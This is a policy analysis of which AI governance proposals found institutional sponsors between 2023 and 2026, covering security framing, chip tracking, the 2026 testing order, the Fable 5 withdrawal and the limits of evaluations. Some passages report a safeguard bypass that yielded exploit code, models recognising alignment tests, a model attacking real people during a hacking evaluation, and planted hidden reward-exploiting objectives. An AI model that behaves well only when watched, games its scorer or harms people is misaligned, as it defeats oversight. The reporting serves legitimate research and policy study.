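Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to "explore all the risks" (quoted in eWeek), from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would work with the defence ministry's laboratory and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

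Kyle also said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the security institute's scope, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The two accounts are compatible, because few of the staff may have been studying bias, but advocates of that research could no longer point to a mandate for it.

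The institute's first money came before the security label, in April 2023, when the government promised £100 million to the taskforce that became the institute. After the name change, the institute continued to work on dangers that don't involve a human enemy, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control.

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). CAISI stayed inside NIST, which now describes it as industry's main contact in government for testing. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a turn away from long-term risk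 and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness.

In the same statement, Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The administration still kept tests for hacking and weapons, though it wanted to cut most other oversight of AI.

Germany followed a similar course. LawAI, the legal research group where Weil is a fellow, examined the plans for a German AI institute and found that the National Security Council's decision seemed to refer mainly to cybersecurity. A junior minister has since suggested a broader scope.

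### Chips

Compute monitoring gained a sponsor when its purpose narrowed. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors could use records kept on AI chips to check whether anyone was breaking agreed rules on training large models. No government took up the scheme. In 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, mainly to stop chips being smuggled to China. Within six months of its passage, the act would require export-controlled chips to have a way to verify their location. Both plans involve tracking chips, but Shavit's could apply to American companies training models at home, while Cotton's bill would not regulate their training.

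A national security case was not always enough, even for chip controls. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped how many advanced chips many countries could buy. The Trump administration repealed it that May, saying it stifled American innovation. The US Department of Commerce later let G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips. It justified the sales as promoting American dominance in AI, so officials used national strength as a reason to sell chips as well as to withhold them.

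Companies also use national security to argue against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines what AI companies told the government when it asked for advice on its AI plans, and finds that they had thoroughly adopted the language of national security. If the United States must beat China to survive, any rule that slows an American company looks dangerous. A security case helps a proposal only if officials believe the proposal will not make the United States lose the race.

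### The June 2026 order and the withdrawal of Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It requires security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can attack computers, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other partners. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. This part of the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

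Ten days later Commerce ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

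Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same code, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has a stake in the result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Commerce let Mythos 5 return to "certain trusted partners" on 26 June, as Fortune (2026) reported, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

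On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It waited until July for clearance to release it widely. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion.

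The legal basis for the restrictions on Fable is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, such as China and Russia, but restricted foreigners from every country. Export law covers the "release" of technology, and a person who types a question into Fable never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make it work. At least one company has sued.

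Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests a rival explanation, that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms for military contracts in February. The limits on GPT-5.6 are evidence that punishment was not the whole explanation, since OpenAI had accepted a Pentagon contract. But OpenAI may have agreed to those limits because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

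Security law provided the institutional home that the Center for AI Policy could not find for its licensing office. No new regulator was needed in June 2026, because the Commerce Department's export bureau could already send binding letters to individual companies and the NSA already employed people who understood hacking. Licensing in practice reached the fifth stage of uptake and bound Anthropic for 18 days, without any public rule that a company could read in advance.

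### Security proposals without sponsors

A crisis hotline between the United States and China has an obvious security case, but no government is known to have adopted a design for one that covers AI. Nobody has settled which incidents would justify a call or how operators would recognise a faked voice. The two countries' defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but China declined an American call in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments. No AI incident has yet frightened the American and Chinese governments in that way. Timing may therefore explain the failure to adopt an AI hotline better than a lack of security appeal does.

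Limits on autonomous weapons had sponsors in one sense, since Human Rights Watch and its allies were campaigning for them and at least 30 countries had called for a ban. But the states with the most advanced weapons held back. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat (2026) reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that experts have two years to write the text and that governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

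Nuclear weapons are a partial exception. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of any decision to use them, and Congress declared a similar policy in its defence act for 2025. These statements were easy to make, since neither country is known to have wanted a computer to make the decision.

Other proposals found sponsors without a security case. Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump both took up public stakes in AI companies on grounds of fairness and national wealth. California required developers to report serious incidents under a public safety law. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) had argued for a similar federal duty by comparing AI development with nuclear power and aviation. States have no armies or spy agencies, so their legislators have less reason to ask whether a proposal protects the nation. A security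 case seems to matter most when the potential sponsor is a national government's executive branch.

### Threats that agencies already handle

Compared side by side, the proposals suggest that governments do not respond equally to all threats.

| Proposal | Source of the danger | Whom it would restrain | Government security sponsor by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of hacking ability | Foreign states and criminals | AI companies | The NSA, Commerce and Britain's institute |
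| Location checks on chips | Smugglers supplying China | Chip makers and buyers | A US senator, with a bill |
| US-China AI hotline | Accident and misunderstanding | Nobody, though both governments must answer | None known |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Armed forces, including a country's own | Those armed forces | Many smaller states, but no leading military power |
| Safeguards against power grabs | A country's own leaders, or AI executives | Those leaders and executives | None known |

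Britain's institute suggests that a proposal didn't need a foreign threat to find a sponsor, because its new team works on fraud and child abuse, which British criminals commit too. An existing agency, the Home Office, already pursues the people who commit these crimes. The first two proposals in the table also gave an existing agency more of its usual work and put the burden on someone else.

Limits on autonomous weapons would restrain the agency that has to sponsor those limits. Research on abuse by one's own government has a worse version of this problem, because the possible abusers include the president or minister to whom the security agencies report. A president would be unlikely to fund an NSA director's request to study how a president might misuse the NSA.

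The theory also suggests that securitization gives the executive exceptional powers that suspend the usual protections against a power grab, such as open debate, court review and a free press. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells repeat Wæver's own warning that states may use a declared threat to expand their power without good reason. People worried about a president who controls AI would gain little by persuading that president to treat AI as an emergency.

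Part of the work could still attract a security sponsor. Auditing a model for loyalty to a chief executive is much like auditing it for loyalty to a foreign spy service, and defence officials have good reason to fear sabotaged software. The Department of War already calls Anthropic a supply chain risk on similar grounds. But officials who paid for such audits would probably test whether the companies' models were disloyal to the government, but not whether military AI would follow a president's illegal order.

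### What security sponsorship gives and what it costs

Security sponsors can get access that researchers cannot get on their own. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and a lot of computing power. Security sponsors also work fast. The June order set a 60-day deadline for the classified test, and the government reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August. By comparison, SB 1047 spent most of a year in California's legislature before Newsom vetoed it.

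One drawback of a national security sponsor is secrecy. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the AI testing framework was still unpublished, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could share them with foreign governments. It remained unpublished in early November, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026). A critic in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a LessWrong post, adds that most staff at AI laboratories have no security clearance, so they cannot read the details of a scheme that governs their work. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. If Anthropic's account is right, a published standard for judging such findings might have spared its customers 18 days without Fable.

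The order is also narrow, because only hacking ability can make a model "covered". A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a biological virus would fall outside it.

For anyone concerned about concentrated power, the greatest drawback is that officials and companies have discretion over which "trusted partners" receive a model first. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives one political party early access before an election and refuses the other. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would be a small example of the exclusive access that Forethought lists among the conditions for a coup. A safety measure adopted for security reasons could therefore increase the risk of concentrated power.

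Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, complains in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that policy work increasingly focuses on how best to securitize AI instead of whether to do so. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also prefer ordinary regulation where it is enough. They point out that drug makers and airlines report their test results without anyone declaring an emergency. But they concede that a government would probably have to securitize AI before it could register and control every model above a certain level of ability.

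The government may be able to keep these powers and later remove some of the secrecy. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the classified benchmark gives the government a way to measure when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need. Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both want Congress to replace the measures improvised in June with a statute that lets the government block a dangerous model under published rules. The Center for American Progress would add court review and a congressional override. Members of Congress have introduced early versions of such a statute, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, but a president who can already stop a model with a letter has little reason to sign either one.

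## Did proposals that could be measured crowd out those that could not?

The voluntary scheme that Trump ordered in June 2026 depends on a classified test of how well an AI model can attack computers, but no agency has a test of how much power an AI company holds over a government. The measurability hypothesis is that this difference in what can be measured decided which proposals found an institutional home. Staff who evaluate models can publish a figure every year for a minister to show Parliament, while staff who study who should own AI, or who should pay for its damage, have much less to show.

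Britain's AI Security Institute illustrates the appeal of measurable proposals. Its testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, an improvement of about 40 times. The government added that the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations". A minister can publish a finding like that without asking anyone to give anything up, whereas a report on public stakes in AI companies would have to discuss who should lose shares.

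Institutions may prefer proposals that produce measurements. Crowding out is a stronger claim, because it also requires that the money, staff or attention spent on evaluations would otherwise have gone to the neglected proposals.

### From test to threshold to response

An evaluation becomes policy when somebody attaches a threshold to it and a response that must follow.

Evaluators choose a danger and build tasks that stand in for it. Convergence Analysis, a research group that reviewed AI regulation in 2024, describes an early example from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR wanted to know whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems, so it built four agents, three on OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave them twelve tasks. All four found a password hidden in a set of files. None tricked a university student into handing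 over login details, and one based its emails on research about the wrong person. METR concluded that the agents were far from being able to spread on their own.

The threshold is the result at which a developer agrees to treat the danger as real. Anthropic acted on its threshold in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological or chemical weapon. It tightened its security against theft of the model and added filters to block dangerous questions about these weapons.

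Governments have mostly adopted tests for AI models without requiring any particular response to the results. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results, including those for bioweapons, hacking and self-replication, but it did not specify any result that would block a release. Under President Trump's order, the NSA sets a threshold, but any steps that follow are voluntary. British testing also depends on companies' consent. In September, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had for the first time released a model without sending it to the institute. The European Union's AI Act is the main exception, because it requires developers of the most capable models to reduce the risks they find.

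### What governance documents cover

The most direct evidence for the hypothesis comes from *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Franklin scored 21 prominent documents, including the AI Act, NIST's risk framework, the Bletchley summit declaration and leading companies' safety policies, on each of 29 risks. A document scored 0 if it did not mention the risk, 1 if it mentioned the risk without any working rule, 2 if it gave specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 if it backed requirements with enforcement, such as audits or penalties. The average of all 609 scores was 0.64.

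| Area of risk | Average of the 21 documents | Anthropic's safety policy | Google DeepMind's safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Security and conflict | 0.73 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Governance and institutions | 0.85 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Human and societal | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Economic and systemic | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The company policies score well on technical risk, where they beat the AI Act, which scored 1.3 on alignment and 0.5 on security. They score near zero on economic risk. Franklin argues that companies ignore the risks they contribute to, such as market concentration and lost jobs, but the scores only partly support this. Both companies scored better than the average document on institutional risk, which includes market concentration among AI laboratories. Anthropic scored no worse than the average on economic risk, so governments and international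 bodies neglected the subject about as much as Anthropic did.

Franklin scored the documents alone and reports no second scorer, so nobody knows how often another reader would have given the same marks, though the excerpts and reasoning behind the scores are public and others can check them. A second reader could easily differ by a point on a single risk, so a small gap, such as 0.85 against 0.73, means little. The gap between 2.3 and 0.3 is too wide to explain that way. The choice of documents is a bigger problem. Franklin picked them partly for their relevance to the most advanced AI, and companies wrote their safety policies to deal with catastrophic misuse and loss of control, so low marks on unemployment were close to guaranteed.

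The *MIT AI Governance Map*, a much larger survey by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, gives similar results. It covers more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents, most of them American, as they stood in March 2026. An AI model sorted them by the risks they address. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, researchers chose that model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. That is a small test, and a full validation is unfinished.

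The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the centralisation of power and the economic and cultural devaluation of human work were among the risks covered by the fewest documents. Security weaknesses and unreliable models were among the most covered, but so was "governance failure", which no test of a model can detect. Environmental harm was among the least covered, although data centres' electricity use is easy to measure. The archive of documents includes only those that deal directly with AI, so it leaves out general tax, antitrust and election law, which contain most rules about wealth and power.

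Low coverage doesn't seem to reflect low concern. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* reports a study in which five of 24 risks still had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even with better precautions. The five included centralised power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The study counted $100 billion of economic losses as a catastrophe, which is a fairly low bar.

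### Proposals that had numbers and still stalled

Franklin does not think measurement is the main obstacle. Job losses can be measured, but dealing with them would take coordinated work by labour ministries, schools and welfare systems, and no institution is responsible for coordinating that work on AI. On this view, rule-makers cover the risks that their existing tools can handle. AI companies were already testing their own models, so testing rules extended an existing practice.

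Several neglected proposals are easier to measure than any danger from a model.

| Proposal | What someone would have to measure | Can anyone do it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | A company's profit and the world's output | Yes, from published figures |
| Tax paid in AI shares | The number of shares | Yes |
| Payments triggered by unemployment | The unemployment rate | Yes, every month |
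| Compute monitoring | AI chips and where they are | Partly |
| Extra safeguards against bioweapons | How much a model would help an attacker | Roughly, through evaluations |
| Punitive damages for uninsurable risk | The chance and cost of a catastrophe that has not happened | Only as a rough estimate |
| Safeguards against power grabs | Hidden loyalties, and one AI project's lead over the rest | Crudely |

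The Windfall Clause, the share tax and the unemployment payments rely on the firmest figures in the table, yet none has bound a company or a government. Safeguards against bioweapons rely on much weaker figures but have reached the fifth stage of uptake in Europe. The simple version of the hypothesis, that institutions adopt whatever they can measure, is therefore wrong.

A narrower version of the claim survives, that proposals have an advantage when they produce current results. Evaluations produce findings about existing products, and a developer can act on them without anyone else's agreement. The Windfall Clause had a precise formula, but in 2020 it gave zero for every AI company, so there was nothing to report. If this reasoning is right, a structural proposal should advance once its figures start to change. Proposals for public stakes in AI companies advanced when the companies' valuations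 soared, but public unease about AI grew at the same time, which could also explain it.

### When tests stop working

The preference for evaluations would matter less if their numbers were always sound. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (summer 2026), Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that they cannot always be. They start from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that people who know how they will be judged work on the measure and neglect the goal behind it. Volkswagen's engineers did this when they wrote software that recognised an emissions test and cut the car's pollution only during the test.

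Engineers had to understand the emissions test to cheat on it, but an AI model can adapt to a test during training without anyone intending it. Test questions also leak into training data, as OpenAI admitted had happened with GPT-4. Developers usually respond by writing a harder test, which Gasser and colleagues think only delays the problem. They want oversight bodies to check regularly whether each test still tracks the danger it is meant to measure, and to give every test an expiry date. They also want regulators to keep several separate measures, because one combined score can hide the fact that a model has become more capable and less safe.

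Misleading scores are a more serious problem for some tests than for others. If questions from a hacking test leak into training, the model will look more dangerous than it is, and a regulator who believes the score will be too cautious. Tests of how a model chooses to behave can make it look safer than it is, because a model that recognises the test may behave well only while it lasts.

Models now very commonly recognise that they may be in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that, in the institute's test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its makers intend. This does not show that the model acted on the possibility. Anthropic's own audits looked for cases in which the model's internal workings linked its awareness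 of a test to a specific choice. These made up 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and between 32% and 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema argues that Anthropic hardly estimates how the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

The size of the effect matters. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations, evaluators will record misbehaviour in about 1.4% of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of its real work, it will misbehave there about 9% of the time, nearly seven times as often as in the evaluations.

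Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use. In July 2026, during one of the British institute's hacking evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on bad grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also attacked in many cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks nothing is real.

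Evaluations are still useful despite these problems, but they are labor-intensive because evaluators must keep replacing tests and checking whether the old ones are still valid. Gasser and colleagues want a new kind of body mainly to evaluate the evaluations. If governments took that advice, more of the field's staff would work on measurement than do now.

### Who designs the tests

*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) raises a different objection, about power. Engineers normally agree on a standard before testing products against it. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization have voting rules and try to balance the interests of manufacturers, customers and regulators. AI companies publish their own tests first and describe them in the language of standards, so people may treat the results as if experts had already agreed on what counts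 as safe.

Authority then moves from people who understand a harm, such as specialists in civil rights or consumer protection, to people who understand AI, many of whom work for the companies that sell it. A company can also choose whichever test suits it, because there is no consensus on which is right. According to Abdu and Jacobs, the same tests serve as marketing, proposed regulation and evidence about whether regulation is necessary.

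Abdu and Jacobs's main example of delay is Senate testimony by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who compared AI with aircraft and cars, described the science of testing AI systems as "in its infancy" and asked for money to develop it. They read this as a case for putting off regulation. The passage also fits a simpler reading, that Amodei wanted the money so that a testing and auditing regime would work. Anthropic's later objections to SB 1047 and its endorsement of SB 53 give slight support to both readings.

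Most of Abdu and Jacobs's evidence is what companies and officials have written, which cannot show that an agency gave up any power as a result. Their argument is strongest for company safety policies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The updates may be improvements, but Anthropic itself revises the thresholds that would restrain it. The argument is weaker for government testing, because British and American officials design evaluations of their own.

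Abdu and Jacobs want governments to keep using evaluations, but they would like the public and specialists in each harm to help settle the standard before anybody writes the test. That would remove some of the speed that makes evaluations attractive to officials.

### The case for measuring first

Measurable rules are easier to enforce because an official can find out whether a company ran a test and what the result was. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it has broken the promise in its charter not to help concentrate power unduly.

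Measurable proposals are also easier to correct. Anthropic could answer the restrictions on Fable, for example, by rerunning the test behind them on other models, but there is no such test for a claim that a company has too much influence in Washington. Critics can also attack Anthropic's published assessments. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accused the company of "gaslighting" readers about one of its autonomy risks.

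Experts also largely agree on testing, which helps a proposal through the "softening up" that Kingdon described. Convergence Analysis cites a 2023 survey in which 98% of experts at least somewhat agreed that leading AI laboratories should take a set of precautions, including evaluations for dangerous capabilities and outside audits. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* summarises another, practical argument for regulating models, which is that controls a developer applies during training and release can reduce misuse by everyone who later uses the model.

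The strongest defence of putting measurable proposals first is that structural rules need evaluations. In 2024 Convergence Analysis argued that the lack of reliable tests was holding lawmakers back, because they could not require a company to pass a test that did not exist. Several neglected proposals do depend on this kind of evidence, including Gabriel Weil's proposals for compulsory insurance and punitive damages. An international inspector would also need to know which models to look for.

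Other proposals could be carried out without model evaluations. An accountant could calculate a windfall payment, and Congress could split command of military robots among several officers. A lack of measurements would be a poor reason to delay these proposals.

### Where the money and staff would have gone

Measurable proposals could crowd out others only if both drew on the same money or people, and nobody has published figures showing how much of any shared pool went to evaluations. The argument for crowding out has to rely on who paid for evaluations and what else they might have funded.

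Measurable proposals probably did not crowd out the others in Britain. Nothing suggests that ministers would otherwise have spent their AI testing institute's money on plans to share AI profits or prevent coups, and engineers who build hacking tests would not otherwise have worked on tax law.

Crowding out is more plausible among private donors and researchers who are not technical specialists. Open Philanthropy paid for early research on AI-enabled coups and also for work on benchmarks, so a grant for one could have gone to the other. A GovAI fellow who can analyse what test results imply about bioterrorism could also study how an international agency should vote. These donors and researchers may still have chosen evaluations because they thought them more important.

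Work on the other proposals grew alongside evaluations, which counts against heavy crowding out, although the neglected proposals might have grown even faster without the competition. European developers came under a legal duty to evaluate their models in August 2025. Between that spring and the end of 2026, research on power grabs expanded, the share tax reached the Senate and state officials sued OpenAI. Evaluations sometimes helped the neglected proposals directly. For example, California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in arose because one of OpenAI's own evaluations went wrong.

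Disclosure did not crowd out liability in California, the most likely case of one proposal replacing another. Newsom vetoed the liability bill, SB 1047, before Scott Wiener introduced the disclosure bill, SB 53.

Franklin suggests that because company policies are so detailed on technical safety, readers may think AI governance as a whole is in better shape than it is and stop looking for gaps. That would crowd out attention even if it diverted no funding. The worry is reasonable, but Franklin gives no example of a legislator who was misled.

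The best evidence of competition for resources comes from within the field of measurement. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 NIST report, which found that evaluations before release had become sophisticated while monitoring of AI systems in use remained underdeveloped. They add that far more resources still go to testing before release. The same evaluators and budgets could have been used for either, but testing before release has a clear deadline and produces a clean result.

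### Putting a number on power

Competition authorities have measured one kind of power for decades. American merger guidelines issued in 2023 add up the squares of companies' market shares and treat a market with a total above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Nvidia's 83% share of AI chip sales would contribute 6,889 by itself. The measure and the threshold exist, but the guidelines apply only to mergers, so they do not cover a company that grows by outselling its rivals.

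Franklin proposes something similar for work. Companies would have to report AI-caused job changes above a certain size, much as banks report unusually large loans to one borrower. Separate rules would take effect automatically when AI systems passed a given level of ability. The reports would give labour ministries regular figures, as testing institutes already have. The requirement would also invite the behaviour Goodhart described, since a company could keep each round of cuts just under the reporting threshold or blame a different cause.

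Political power is harder to measure. Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration depends on whether anyone can still meaningfully contest a group's power, and no index measures that. Researchers have made more progress on the narrower question of whether an auditor can find an objective that someone has hidden in a model.

Researchers can test whether auditors detect hidden objectives by planting one in a model. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then gave it to four teams without telling them the objective. Three teams found it. The fourth could question the model but could not examine its inner workings or its training data. A regulator could in principle use such experiments to measure auditors' detection rates and require a certain rate before they certify a model. Four teams and one model are far too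 few to set that requirement, and this experiment did not test for hidden loyalty to a person.

Test awareness is a problem for these audits because a secretly loyal model would have every reason to behave well whenever it detected a test. Auditors who examine the training data and the model's internals depend less on its behaviour, so access to both matters more than skilful questioning. Companies control that access. Anthropic already assesses a closely related danger, which it calls "deliberately engineered misalignment", and its August report judged the risk low in less than a page. The assessment may be right, but the people best placed to plant a loyalty in a company's model work for the company, so an audit would be more useful if the auditors reported to a court or a legislative committee.

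## Which proposals were stranded when governments turned from safety to innovation in 2025?

Testing restrains AI companies only if someone acts on the results. President Biden's 2023 executive order partly met this condition by requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their test results to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. About three weeks later, his vice-president urged other governments to regulate AI companies lightly.

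The turn to innovation could have stranded four proposals that had sponsors in 2023 or 2024: a federal licensing agency, Senator Mitt Romney's bill for an oversight office, compulsory testing before release, and the AI bill that Britain's Labour Party promised voters. Most of them were in trouble before Trump took office, though if political timing decides which proposals find a home, the turn should have stranded some that had been doing well.

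### Dating the turn

The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked 78 orders and memoranda, including Biden's AI order, on subjects from voting access to Arctic oil leases. Its opening section criticises diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy, but gives no specific reason for revoking the AI order.

Three days later, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) committed the country to "global AI dominance". Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered this goal. They also had 180 days to write an action plan, which was published on 23 July.

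On 11 February Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI summit in Paris, a successor to the safety summit at Bletchley Park. He told delegates that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not safety, Shivaram (2025) reported for NPR. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and said he would like to see a "deregulatory flavor" at the conference, according to extracts in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025).

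About 60 countries signed the Paris AI summit's declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Downing Street complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). The University of Oxford's expert comment *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* attributes Britain's refusal partly to a wish to stay close to Washington and partly to its existing preference for lighter regulation.

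The shift from safety to growth began before Trump returned to office, though his return probably hastened it. Britain published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a growth programme, a week before his inauguration. The European Union had been worrying about its competitiveness since a September 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister. *Acceleration is not a strategy* (Powell and Jung, 2026) dates Europe's shift from governance to growth across 2024 and 2025.

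In the United States, the Trump administration's Republican allies in Congress also put a ten-year ban on state AI rules into a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an executive order meant to limit state AI laws (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026). Because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, he directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

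Congress remained interested in AI in 2025, but it heard more often from the companies it might regulate. Stanford HAI counted 102 AI witnesses at congressional hearings that year, up from five in 2017. Over the same period, industry's share of witnesses rose from 13% to 37%, while academia's fell to 15%.

### A federal licensing agency

The licensing proposal came from Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. They announced it in a framework for AI legislation on 8 September 2023.

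The framework published by Senator Blumenthal's office would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they built sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, developers would have had to test models before release, manage their risks and report serious incidents. The body could have audited applicants, and its staff would have had to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. It would also have reported on AI's economic effects, including on employment, so it might have taken on some of the structural work that later had no institutional home.

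The proposal had support. Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked the same subcommittee for a licensing agency that May. The Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group whose head later compiled the list of orphaned policies, backed licensing in its *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*. CSET pointed out that Congress would first have to define the scheme's main elements.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. The senators missed that date and do not appear to have introduced a licensing bill before the Congress ended in January 2025. By then the idea had been public for sixteen months, most of them under a president who favoured AI safety measures.

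The turn did hurt licensing in one respect. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. The two senators still introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act that September. According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the bill would require developers to submit advanced systems for testing before deployment and penalize those that refused. The tests would check whether a system could be turned into a weapon and whether people could lose control of it. The Energy Department would collect the results to help Congress decide on permanent oversight.

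This bill would require less than the 2023 framework but is more useful to a legislator, because it has legal text and names a department to do the work. Congress has not passed it. The sponsors wrote their most concrete proposal eight months after the political climate turned against them, so the turn does not seem to have left licensing without a sponsor.

### Romney's oversight office

Romney's bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), was better prepared than any other American proposal of the period. He introduced it on 19 December 2024 with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with a Senate-confirmed head and an authorised budget of $50 million.

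The office would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, if they were broadly capable or designed for work in fields such as biology or hacking. Release would have worked as follows:

1. Within a year of the law's passage, the office would design an evaluation measuring how much a model increased chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, compared with what a person could do without it.
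2. The developer would run the evaluation and send in the results with a notice that it wanted to release the model.
3. The office could then open a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days.
4. If the safeguards were inadequate, the head of the office could prohibit release, and would have to explain why.
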